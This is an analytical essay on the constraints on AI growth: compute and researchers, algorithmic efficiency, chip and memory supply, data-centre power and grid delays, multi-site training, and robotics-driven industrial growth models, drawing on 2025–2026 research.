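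Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive and suggest better tests. A lab could give its teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute and compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of human staff. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would achieve little, the two are complements.

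Chips may not be the only limit on a large AI workforce. METR measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, for a given amount of money. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human researchers declined much more slowly. The agents had money for chips as well as for their own running costs, so they seem to have run out of good ideas. This was one run on one task, in July 2026, and newer models may keep making progress for longer. In a report from the same month, summarised on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell makes the more general point that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may be capped by how well they can divide up their work and combine the results.

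The evidence leans slightly towards chips and researchers being complements in work on the largest models.

### Better algorithms in place of more chips

Labs also get more out of their chips by improving their software. If a new training method needs half as much compute to reach a given level of capability, 100 chips can do what 200 did before. Researchers multiply the actual compute by the gain in efficiency to get "effective compute". Better training data can have the same effect as a better algorithm, and most estimates don't separate the two.

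The usual estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. This covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho raised his best guess to tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for developers matching a capability that others have already reached. These developers can copy known methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, so this rate is a better measure of how fast a capability spreads than of how fast the best models improve.

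Even threefold progress a year would be faster than the growth in chip production, but some of the measured progress may depend on having more chips.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the historical gains by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed modern improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of 22,000 for the whole period.

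Much of the difference comes from the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. The LSTM in these experiments needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extend this trend to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, which was far less than the largest used, and attribute a 352-fold gain to the original switch from LSTMs to transformers. Another 3.7-fold gain came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Including smaller improvements, they can account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and the better balance, both of which help more at larger scale.

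A lab that stopped adding compute would lose much of what people call algorithmic progress. It might also overlook an invention as important as the transformer, because such inventions can look unimpressive in small tests.

The size of the effect is open to doubt. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for the same effect in data on published models and found it negligible, though it included no controlled experiments. Ho points out that models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found methods that suit large scale because they were planning to scale up. A lab with a fixed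 supply of chips would have more reason to look for methods that work well at small scale.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight chips, gives some idea of what such a lab might achieve. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) reports a gain at this fixed scale of about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, or about 2.2-fold with better use of data.

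| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | One small model, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold (2.2 with better data) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at growing scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess in 2026 | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

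If algorithmic efficiency grows 1.6-fold a year, the compute needed for a given result halves every 18 months, whereas at threefold growth it halves about every eight months. A freeze on chips would therefore slow software progress without stopping it. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier specification, better algorithms do little to relieve the shortage of experiments. They make experiments more efficient, but they make the leading model more powerful by the same proportion, and experiments have to scale with that model.

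### How a chip gets made

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips, then pay another company to manufacture them. The most difficult stage of manufacturing is lithography, which uses light to print patterns onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. For the finest patterns, chipmakers need extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells commercially. Chipmakers repeat the printing, etching and coating many times until the wafer holds dozens of finished processors, called logic dies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones.

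A processor also needs memory to hold the model's parameters while it works. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips so that data can move in and out quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. In the last stage, advanced packaging, a manufacturer joins the processor and the memory stacks on a common base with thousands of tiny connections. The finished chips need a data centre with enough electricity to run them.

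AI chips require logic dies, memory and packaging in nearly fixed proportions. Suppose the industry can make logic dies for 12 million chips a year, memory for 9 million and packaging for 10 million. It will produce 9 million chips, and another lithography machine for logic dies won't change that. If memory makers expand capacity by a third, output will rise only to 10 million, because packaging becomes the limit.

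Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than logic dies, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory is the most likely constraint in late 2026 as well, though this is an inference from how people now use AI. An agent working on a long task has to keep a record of everything it has read and done, which takes up memory on the chip. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), writing for the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, report that long agent tasks now dominate the work of AI systems in commercial use. Such tasks can greatly reduce how much text the chips produce. Epoch AI estimates that the world's chips at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (pieces of words) a second from one capable open model, depending largely on how much text each request contained.

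How long a shortage lasts depends on what manufacturers have to build. Packaging lines can sometimes go into existing buildings. A new memory or logic factory usually takes several years, since the company has to build a cleanroom, install the machines and then learn to make chips with few defects. Memory makers can convert lines that produce ordinary memory, which is faster but leaves less memory for phones and laptops. High prices in 2026 may therefore bring more memory from converted lines within months, but a large increase requires factories that companies began building years earlier.

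### How fast capacity is growing

Chip production is still growing very quickly by the standards of any other industry. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Demand still exceeded supply in November, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

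A single lab can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled. OpenAI had room to gain share because the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute. They used the equivalent of about 6 million H100s at the end of that year, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total at more than 15 million. Labs can't keep gaining share forever, so their growth will eventually have to slow to the rate at which factories can make chips.

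The capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than raw computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this capacity had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had risen 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, both of which are much better in newer chips. If labs kept dividing their chips between uses in the same way, they could run nearly 1.8 times as many AI researchers per unit of raw computing power as a year earlier. Some experiments would benefit too, especially in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and spends much of its time on inference. But ordinary training experiments depend more on raw computing power, so the number of AI researchers that labs can run is growing faster than the capacity to test their ideas.

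## Electricity and data centres

A new AI chip generates no revenue until it is installed in a data centre with enough electricity to run it. The largest AI sites now need about a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW). That would supply 750,000 American homes, according to Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026). Companies can build a site this large faster than utilities can connect it to the grid.

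### From empty land to running chips

A developer starts by finding land, applying for permits and asking the local utility for a connection. The utility works out how the new load would change flows through its network and what it has to upgrade. The site also needs large transformers to reduce the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level that buildings can use. If the region is short of generation, somebody has to build a power station too. Meanwhile, contractors put up the buildings, install the cooling equipment and chips, and wire the chips together.

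The utility's date for delivering power is the least reliable date in a data centre's schedule. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) describes utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029, usually without paying a penalty. Developers therefore order power equipment before they have a customer. Chevron, for example, ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the deal to sell Microsoft their electricity (Global Data Center Hub, *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*, 2026). *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), which tracks individual projects through satellite images and official filings, reports some of the longest delays.

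| Step | Time in the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Air-quality permit for onsite gas | 5 months planned, then 8, in one disputed case | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Full grid connection | Often several years | Osmonbekov |
| Large transformer | 128 weeks on average, 144 for the biggest | Global Data Center Hub |
| New gas power station | At least 4 years | Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Start of construction to 1 GW | 1 to 3.6 years | Epoch AI |
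| Finished roof to operation, including chips | About 150 days | Epoch AI |
| Whole project, from buying the land | Can exceed 4 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |

Many of these steps overlap, so adding their times would overstate the total. Constructing the building is often one of the easier steps. One developer in New Jersey planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a site in four months. The shell went up very quickly, but late equipment and slow cooling installation stretched the job to 10 or 11 months, which is still fast for the industry.

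### Why the grid takes longer

A company building a data centre controls most of the work on its own site, so it can order prefabricated parts and open one building at a time. A grid operator can't treat a new connection as a separate project, because each one changes the flow of power elsewhere on the grid.

American grid operators generally study connection requests in order of arrival and charge little for a place in the queue, so developers file speculative ones. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that developers withdrew 72% of the requests they had made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of projects later in the queue. The median power station waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Data centres wait in a separate queue with similar problems. Utilities are also out of practice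 because American electricity demand barely grew for about 25 years.

Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, cites an insurance broker's finding that power to data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000, while American grid capacity has grown 2%. The gap between these rates overstates the strain on the grid, because data centres took only about 5% of its capacity in 2025. At 19% growth, they would take up about another 1% of capacity in a year, half of what the grid adds. But electric cars, heating and new factories will draw on the other half, and data centres are concentrated in a few places.

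### How much electricity AI will need

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2026 that the world's data centres had used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average draw of about 55 GW. It projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of global electricity demand. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

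Tripling in five years means consumption grows about 25% a year, a sharp slowdown from the 50% rise in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. Together, these rates would let computing power grow about 1.75-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold at the 2025 rate of consumption growth. Either the IEA's projection is too low, or the growth of AI compute has to slow before 2030. The IEA does cite shortages of chips and power equipment as reasons to doubt faster growth in the near term.

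Developers who can't wait for a grid connection are building their own generators on site, mostly gas-fired. Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. Many of these onsite projects are still plans, though. IEA satellite tracking found that only about one-fifth of those in the United States had started clearing land or building.

Data centres that rely on onsite power need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than they use, because without a grid connection they need their own spares in case a turbine breaks. Demand from AI servers can also swing by more than half of their rated load within a second. Gas plants have difficulty following such swings, so the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes onsite batteries as critical for the next generation of sites.

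### The largest sites

By November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. These estimates exclude power for cooling, and about one in five is likely to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

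The size of the largest single data-centre site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI fitted this trend to only six records and gives a 90% range of 8 to 13 months for the doubling time. Expansions planned for early 2027 roughly match the trend, but the three record-breaking sites due in 2028 are about half the size it predicts. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown. A company that matched the fastest construction so far could still start building in 2027 and open a larger site in 2028.

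### Whether power will cap AI growth

Many people in 2025 expected electricity to stop AI's growth within a few years. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called electricity supply the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. The same year, Anthropic estimated that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and warned that the country's energy system wasn't equipped for this.

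Newer figures support the worry about the grid. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the American grid will have no spare capacity by 2027, once operators set aside the reserves they need for reliability. At its auction for 2027–28, PJM, the country's largest grid, secured a reserve of 14.4% against a target of 20%. Few new gas plants will open before 2028, because any plant opening by then would already need to be well under construction.

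In December 2025 Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, because AI companies can afford to work around the grid by paying for onsite gas, batteries and flexible demand. Ontiveros and colleagues also expect the labs to get their power, and estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing brings in tens of billions of dollars a year. Suppose a 1 GW site earns $10 billion a year, and onsite electricity costs 5 cents more per kilowatt-hour than grid power. At full load the site uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so it pays about $440 million extra, or 4% of its revenue. Waiting two years for grid power would cost it $20 billion in revenue.

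Labs have also become more tolerant of power cuts. Data centres traditionally aimed to be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Many of Meta's AI sites have no backup generators and aim for 99%, which allows more than three days. Such sites may need fewer spare turbines than the IEA's range suggests.

Flexible demand means using less electricity when the grid is strained. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of their equipment sits idle the rest of the time. If data centres paused some work or switched to batteries during peak hours, roughly 100 GW of them could connect to American grids without new power stations or lines, according to a Duke University report cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. Each site would still need its own transformers, which can take years to arrive.

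Forecasts of onsite power differ widely. The IEA expects onsite gas to supply 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, while Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think the potential market for onsite equipment will pass 50 GW a year by 2029. A potential market is larger than what companies install, and some of the equipment would be spare capacity, but it is still hard to see how both forecasts could be right. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and equipment makers, so its higher figure calls for some caution.

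### What companies built in 2026

Early in 2026, the data company Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30% to 50% of the data centre capacity due worldwide that year would not open on time. Developers had promised at least 16 GW but were building only about 5 GW. Delays were already common. Of the 110 projects due in 2025, 26% had run late, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). Yet a record of nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites a Sightline analyst who said 2026 was on track to beat it.

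Some news outlets took these figures to mean that developers had cancelled or delayed half of American capacity. Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW. They argued that most of the "delayed" projects had never had the financing, equipment or grid agreements to open in 2026. Their own year-end forecast for sites that the big cloud companies build for themselves had changed by only about 1% in six months. They are probably right about the cancellations. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* describes an announced data centre as "a claim on power, land, equipment, cooling, interconnection, and political permission".

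Epoch AI's forecasts from late 2025 can be checked more precisely because they cover specific sites and months. It expected five sites to pass 1 GW of total power, including cooling, between January and July 2026. New Carlisle seems to have done so in March instead of January, and Colossus 2, due in February, by June. Abilene, due in July, was at about 1 GW by November. The other two, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fayetteville site, were no larger than Abilene in November and probably hadn't passed 1 GW. For the best-funded projects, the delays look like months rather than years.

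Oracle's planned campus for OpenAI in New Mexico is an exception, and suggests that developers can't always get around the limits of the grid by spending more. Oracle wanted to power it with onsite gas turbines. State regulators found that the turbines could emit far more pollution than the application allowed for, received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing. In April, Oracle switched to fuel cells, which are cleaner but also run on gas. The gas had to come through a new pipeline, which the state refused to let cross public land. Federal regulators then opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029.

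Local opposition has grown since then. On 3 November, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in all but one. Ohio had 21 of these measures (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), and four of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 MW, about a fortieth of New Carlisle's capacity. In an October poll, 71% of people in Ohio wanted a temporary halt to new data centres. Knuhtsen and colleagues had dismissed earlier bans because they mostly covered places where few people were building data centres. That reasoning is harder to apply to Ohio, which has more than 200 of them.

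The evidence from 2026 favours Epoch AI's side of the argument, at least for the richest companies, and the shortage of memory chips was probably a tighter limit than power that year. But 2026 was an incomplete test, because companies planned the sites that opened that year when the grid had more spare capacity and local opposition was less organised. If power does limit growth, the effect is more likely to show in 2028, when the planned sites fall below the trend.

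### What a twelve-month delay would cost

If the largest data centre has 1 GW of capacity today and that maximum doubles every ten months, the largest site a year from now should have about 2.3 GW (2^(12/10)). A twelve-month delay at every leading site would leave the maximum at 1 GW on that date, 2.3 times lower than without the delay. If growth then resumed at its old rate, the gap would stay at 2.3-fold. A delay at only one site would matter less, because another company's site would become the largest.

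Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips perform more computation per watt. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months, so a twelve-month delay to this trend would leave the largest site with about 30% of the capacity it would otherwise have had by a given date.

If a lab's compute normally grows 3.3-fold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, effective compute grows about tenfold a year (3.3 × 3), so losing a factor of 3.3 sets the lab back about six months. This estimate is probably a little optimistic, because some algorithms may improve more slowly without more chips. But it also assumes that the lab would have used the whole site to train one model. Final training runs take a small share of a lab's compute, so a lab short of power could limit the delay to its next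 model by cutting back on experiments or service to customers.

### Training across several sites

A lab can also avoid needing one very large power connection by training a model at several sites at once. In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through different data. After every step, the groups combine the changes they have calculated so the copies stay identical. This is quick inside one building, but between cities its speed depends on the fibre-optic links.

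Suppose the changes for a model with a trillion parameters come to 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. A link that carries 10 terabits a second can send them in 1.6 seconds, adding little to a 20-second step. A link with a tenth of that capacity would take 16 seconds and could nearly double the step's length, unless the sites compress the changes or combine them less often. Distance matters much less, since a signal crosses 3,000 kilometres of fibre in about 15 milliseconds.

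In October 2025 Epoch AI described how a developer could spread a 10 GW training run over a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. Each would need about 830 MW, roughly what Abilene has now. Smaller sites can use spare grid capacity wherever it exists, and they would make it harder for a government to regulate training through the power supply. The run still needs 10 GW in total, so splitting it up helps with a shortage of grid connections but not of power stations. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they try splitting a run this way.

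## Robots and physical production

People still build the data centres and power stations that AI depends on. AI can plan some of that work, but electricians, welders and crane operators have to do it. If mass-produced robots could replace these workers, the number of workers would no longer limit how fast the physical economy grows. Estimates of how long this will take range from less than ten years to fifty or more.

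### Why office work came first

Hans Moravec, the roboticist behind Moravec's paradox, thought evolution explained why walking is harder for machines than long calculations. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things very well and don't notice how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are bad enough at it that machines can overtake them.

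Another explanation is that handling objects takes more computing power than reasoning. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) estimates that a language model's reasoning takes 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations a second, and skilled handling of objects 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. The top of the second range is hard to believe, since a common central estimate for the whole human brain, which reasons as well as controlling two hands, is about 10¹⁵. It also seems to include the computation needed to simulate physics, which a robot needs mostly in training.

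Data probably matters more. Office work produces documents, messages and meeting notes, as Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar point out in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), but someone has to pay to record physical work. A program can also fail a million times overnight without causing physical damage.

### Software, data and bodies

A useful robot needs software to control it, data to train that software, and a body that manufacturers can make cheaply and in volume.

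The newest robot control software combines slow, high-level reasoning with fast motor control. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson posted a set of handling tasks that he thought were beyond current robots. Within months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* (2026), by Damon Binder of the funder Coefficient Giving, describes these results and reports that nobody had yet done Holson's harder second set.

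A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task, but not how often it fails. Suppose a robot handles 1,000 parts a day. At 99% reliability it fails ten times a day, and at 99.99% once every ten days. Self-driving cars took many years to make that kind of improvement. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with METR's Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Waymo's taxis now run in more than ten American cities, but the company still has to map each new city and adapt its software. Binder thinks 99.9% is good enough in a factory if the AI detects and corrects its own mistakes. That seems right for mistakes that are easy to fix, such as dropping a bolt, but not for those that can do serious damage, such as dropping a steel beam.

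People usually collect training data by steering a robot through the same task many times by remote control, and a model learns to imitate them. Each hour of data therefore costs an hour of wages. The collections that Binder reviews cover mostly light household and tabletop work, with few examples of tool use or heavy force. Data on touch is even scarcer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks stresses that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors; today's grippers have almost none.

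The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, bringing the total in use to 5 million, up 9% in a year. At that growth rate, the total would double in about eight years. Most industrial robots repeat fixed motions, and setting one up can cost several times as much as the robot. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics, according to the federation's *Press Releases* (2026).

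The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from almost nothing. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026, which brought the year's total to more than 38,000 (Vedomosti, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026). Counts for the first half of the year vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three, ranging from 19,100 to 30,000, while Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports more than 40,000 from China alone.

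The highest count probably uses a looser definition of a humanoid. AgiBot, the market leader, had made only 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its main rival, Unitree, had made about 18,000 by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). By Counterpoint's count, these two companies sell about three-quarters of the world's humanoids.

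Few of these machines are used in production. Entertainment, research, teaching and data collection took more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, manufacturing 13% and warehouses 5%, according to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Manufacturing's share of Counterpoint's 22,000 comes to about 2,900 robots, while factories install some 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months. Unitree's small G1 lists at $13,500, so price isn't the obstacle. Lee worries more about durability, because even a cheap robot is a poor investment if it goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow.

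### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for a feedback loop in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, and they divide it into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A builder might wear a camera and an earpiece and take instructions from a system that can see the whole site. In the second, robots replace the builders, and a network of factories makes everything needed to build more factories like them. No single robot has to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that can assemble a wide range of structures. Small things take less time to build, so the authors think output could eventually double in days or weeks. Their evidence is an analogy with animals rather than a design for such machines. Fruit-fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.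 This stage is far more speculative than the other two.

They estimate that the first stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold. AI coaching might make the average worker about twice as productive, close to the best workers today. Better planning might make the average firm about three times as productive, like today's top firms. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Multiplying 2 by 3 by 2 gives 12, which they round down to 10. Their forum summary, *The industrial explosion*, argues that this could happen within a few years.

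That looks too fast, because the three gains multiply only if the supply of other inputs keeps up. Twice as many builders working twice as fast, for example, need four times as much concrete. AI can cut waste and run machines longer, but a tenfold rise would soon run into shortages of cement works, cranes and power.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the stock of robots would at first double in about a year. They note that American manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 to produce $2.6 trillion of value, so if all of its output were new capital, it could replace itself in about two years. They expect the gains from running factories day and night to outweigh the time and labour that construction takes, and superb AI management to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

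Their other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, enough to cover a $100,000 purchase price in five months. Their estimate rises to between one and two years because new factories cost more than rented space and take longer than a few weeks to build. They then halve that estimate because AI would do the engineering and management that now make up much of a robot's cost.

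The second method is weaker, as they acknowledge. A large increase in robots would drive down the wages that the calculation relies on, and an economy also has to double its mines and power stations. Their estimate also varies, from about a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

### Growth rates from an input-output table

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. Combined with a record of each industry's buildings and machines, it shows how fast an economy could grow if labor cost nothing.

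In a hypothetical economy, 200 identical machines make only steel and more machines. In a year, each machine can either make ten tonnes of steel or turn ten tonnes of steel into a new machine. If 100 machines make steel, the other 100 can build 100 new machines from it, and the stock grows by 50%. If 20 old machines also wear out each year, the stock grows by 40% in the first year and, if growth continues at that rate, doubles in about two years. An uneven split slows growth. If 150 machines make steel, only 50 are left to build new ones, and two-thirds of the steel goes unused.

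With hundreds of industries, the same calculation becomes

**x** = *A***x** + *D***x** + *gK***x**

Here **x** lists the output of each industry, and *g* is the growth rate. For each unit of output, *A* gives the materials that industries use up, *D* gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and *K* gives the equipment they need. All output goes back into production. Every industry can have a positive output at only one value of *g*, which is the fastest growth rate the whole economy can sustain. Real economies grow far more slowly because new machines are little use without more workers.

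In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder applies this to 2017 American tables covering 398 industries. He keeps production methods unchanged but replaces people with $30,000 robots and rented computing.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years |
| Firms pay for robots and computing instead | 1.2 years |
| Plants run as hard as in a national emergency | 0.9 years |
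| Mining needs twice the equipment, and new capital takes time to install | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

In Binder's model, a robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy takes about a year to double because robots are a small part of what it has to build. Payback time is therefore a poor guide to how fast the economy grows. If robots and computing cost ten times as much and plants run at their normal hours, the economy still doubles in just over two years.

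Binder's answer is close to Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two aren't independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the approach behind their first method, and both calculations assume full automation.

### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy has plenty of shops, homes and hospitals, but too few machine-tool makers for rapid industrial growth. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models a shift towards industrial production, with people's consumption held at today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Energy output takes longest to double because power stations need so much capital, and Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size. At normal working hours, energy output first doubles after about 4.3 years and doubles again about two years later. The first doubling also takes 4.3 years with longer working hours, half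 of output going to investment, and an average wait of six months before new capital starts operating.

These results also cast doubt on the quick tenfold gain from AI-directed workers. In Binder's model, energy output takes more than seven years to grow eightfold at normal working hours, even when labour is free and unlimited. The model keeps methods as they were in 2017, so better methods could make growth faster, but they would have to improve very quickly.

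### Ore, building time and permits

Metal shortages wouldn't stop this growth. Copper is the most worrying case. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times today's size, miners would dig ore containing 0.15% copper, down from about 0.5% now, and need roughly 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Oil is scarcer, since building the capital for an economy four times larger would use up most of the world's reserves. Switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would push the doubling time closer to two years.

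Sector averages can also conceal shortages of particular goods. A commenter on Binder's first post suggested that advanced chips might delay all other production because of their long lead times. Binder doubted it but hadn't investigated in detail, and he conceded that a larger sector in his tables could conceal such a bottleneck. The objection deserves a better answer, since only one company sells the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips.

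Construction time is a more serious problem. Binder thinks round-the-clock robot crews could build large industrial buildings in three to six months, citing Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days. But a new American gas power station takes at least four years, and energy is the slowest sector in his model. If a company spends evenly over four years, the average dollar is spent two years before it earns anything. In his results, each extra half-year of average delay adds about a year and a half to the first doubling. An average delay of two years across the whole economy would therefore push the first doubling to nearly nine years, though that is an extreme case because most equipment arrives much sooner.

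Regulation works partly through the same delays. A summary from Forethought describes annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation, but the tables reflect only the rules that American firms faced in 2017, so they can't show the effect of new permits or a ban. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that bans won't last, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere and some country would want the profits. This is a persuasive reason to doubt a permanent halt, but a much less persuasive reason to doubt delay. American voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot on them in November, even though data centres are also hugely profitable.

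### Tasks that resist automation

The estimates so far assume that machines can do every necessary task. Pascual Restrepo's 2025 growth model assumes something similar, that enough computing power can do any human work, so wages shrink to almost none of national income. Bara changes this for physical work. The amount of a task that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is computing power and *α* is the computing power that replaces one unit of labour. For some essential physical tasks, Bara sets *α* at infinity. People keep those tasks however cheap computing becomes, and they continue to earn a fixed share of income.

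The income share stays fixed only because Bara uses an elasticity of substitution of one. If the elasticity is below one, as the evidence on weak links suggests, those workers would receive nearly all the income, and growth would slow to whatever pace they could manage. A physical task that machines can't do would then be a bigger obstacle than Bara's result implies.

Bara gives a numerical example, not a forecast, in which machines take over office work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. It starts with 10²² computing operations a year for the whole world, but existing AI chips can perform about that many every second. Correcting this number alone cuts the 92 years to about six. The example also assumes only half a million workers, and a realistic workforce would lengthen the time again. The important unknown is how many tasks have a very high *α*, which can't be determined from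 a growth model.

In a rough estimate, Binder sorts the tasks of the occupations that his fast-growing economy would need by what a machine would require to do them. More than half are unnecessary or can be done from a desk. Another 6% involve operating vehicles or cranes, and 8% involve inspecting or measuring things. The remaining 33% need movement and skilled handling. Half of that manual work is in factories, about a third is outdoors, and the rest is maintenance and repair.

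He guesses that today's machines couldn't do a few per cent of the work, even with excellent AI controlling them. The hardest jobs are routing floppy cables and working by touch alone, as when a mechanic reaches behind a panel for a connector. He is more confident about construction, though he admits he hasn't graded it task by task. His best evidence that clumsy hands are good enough is that amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers operated by a cable. It's a good argument, although the wearer still has a human shoulder and can feel the cable pull.

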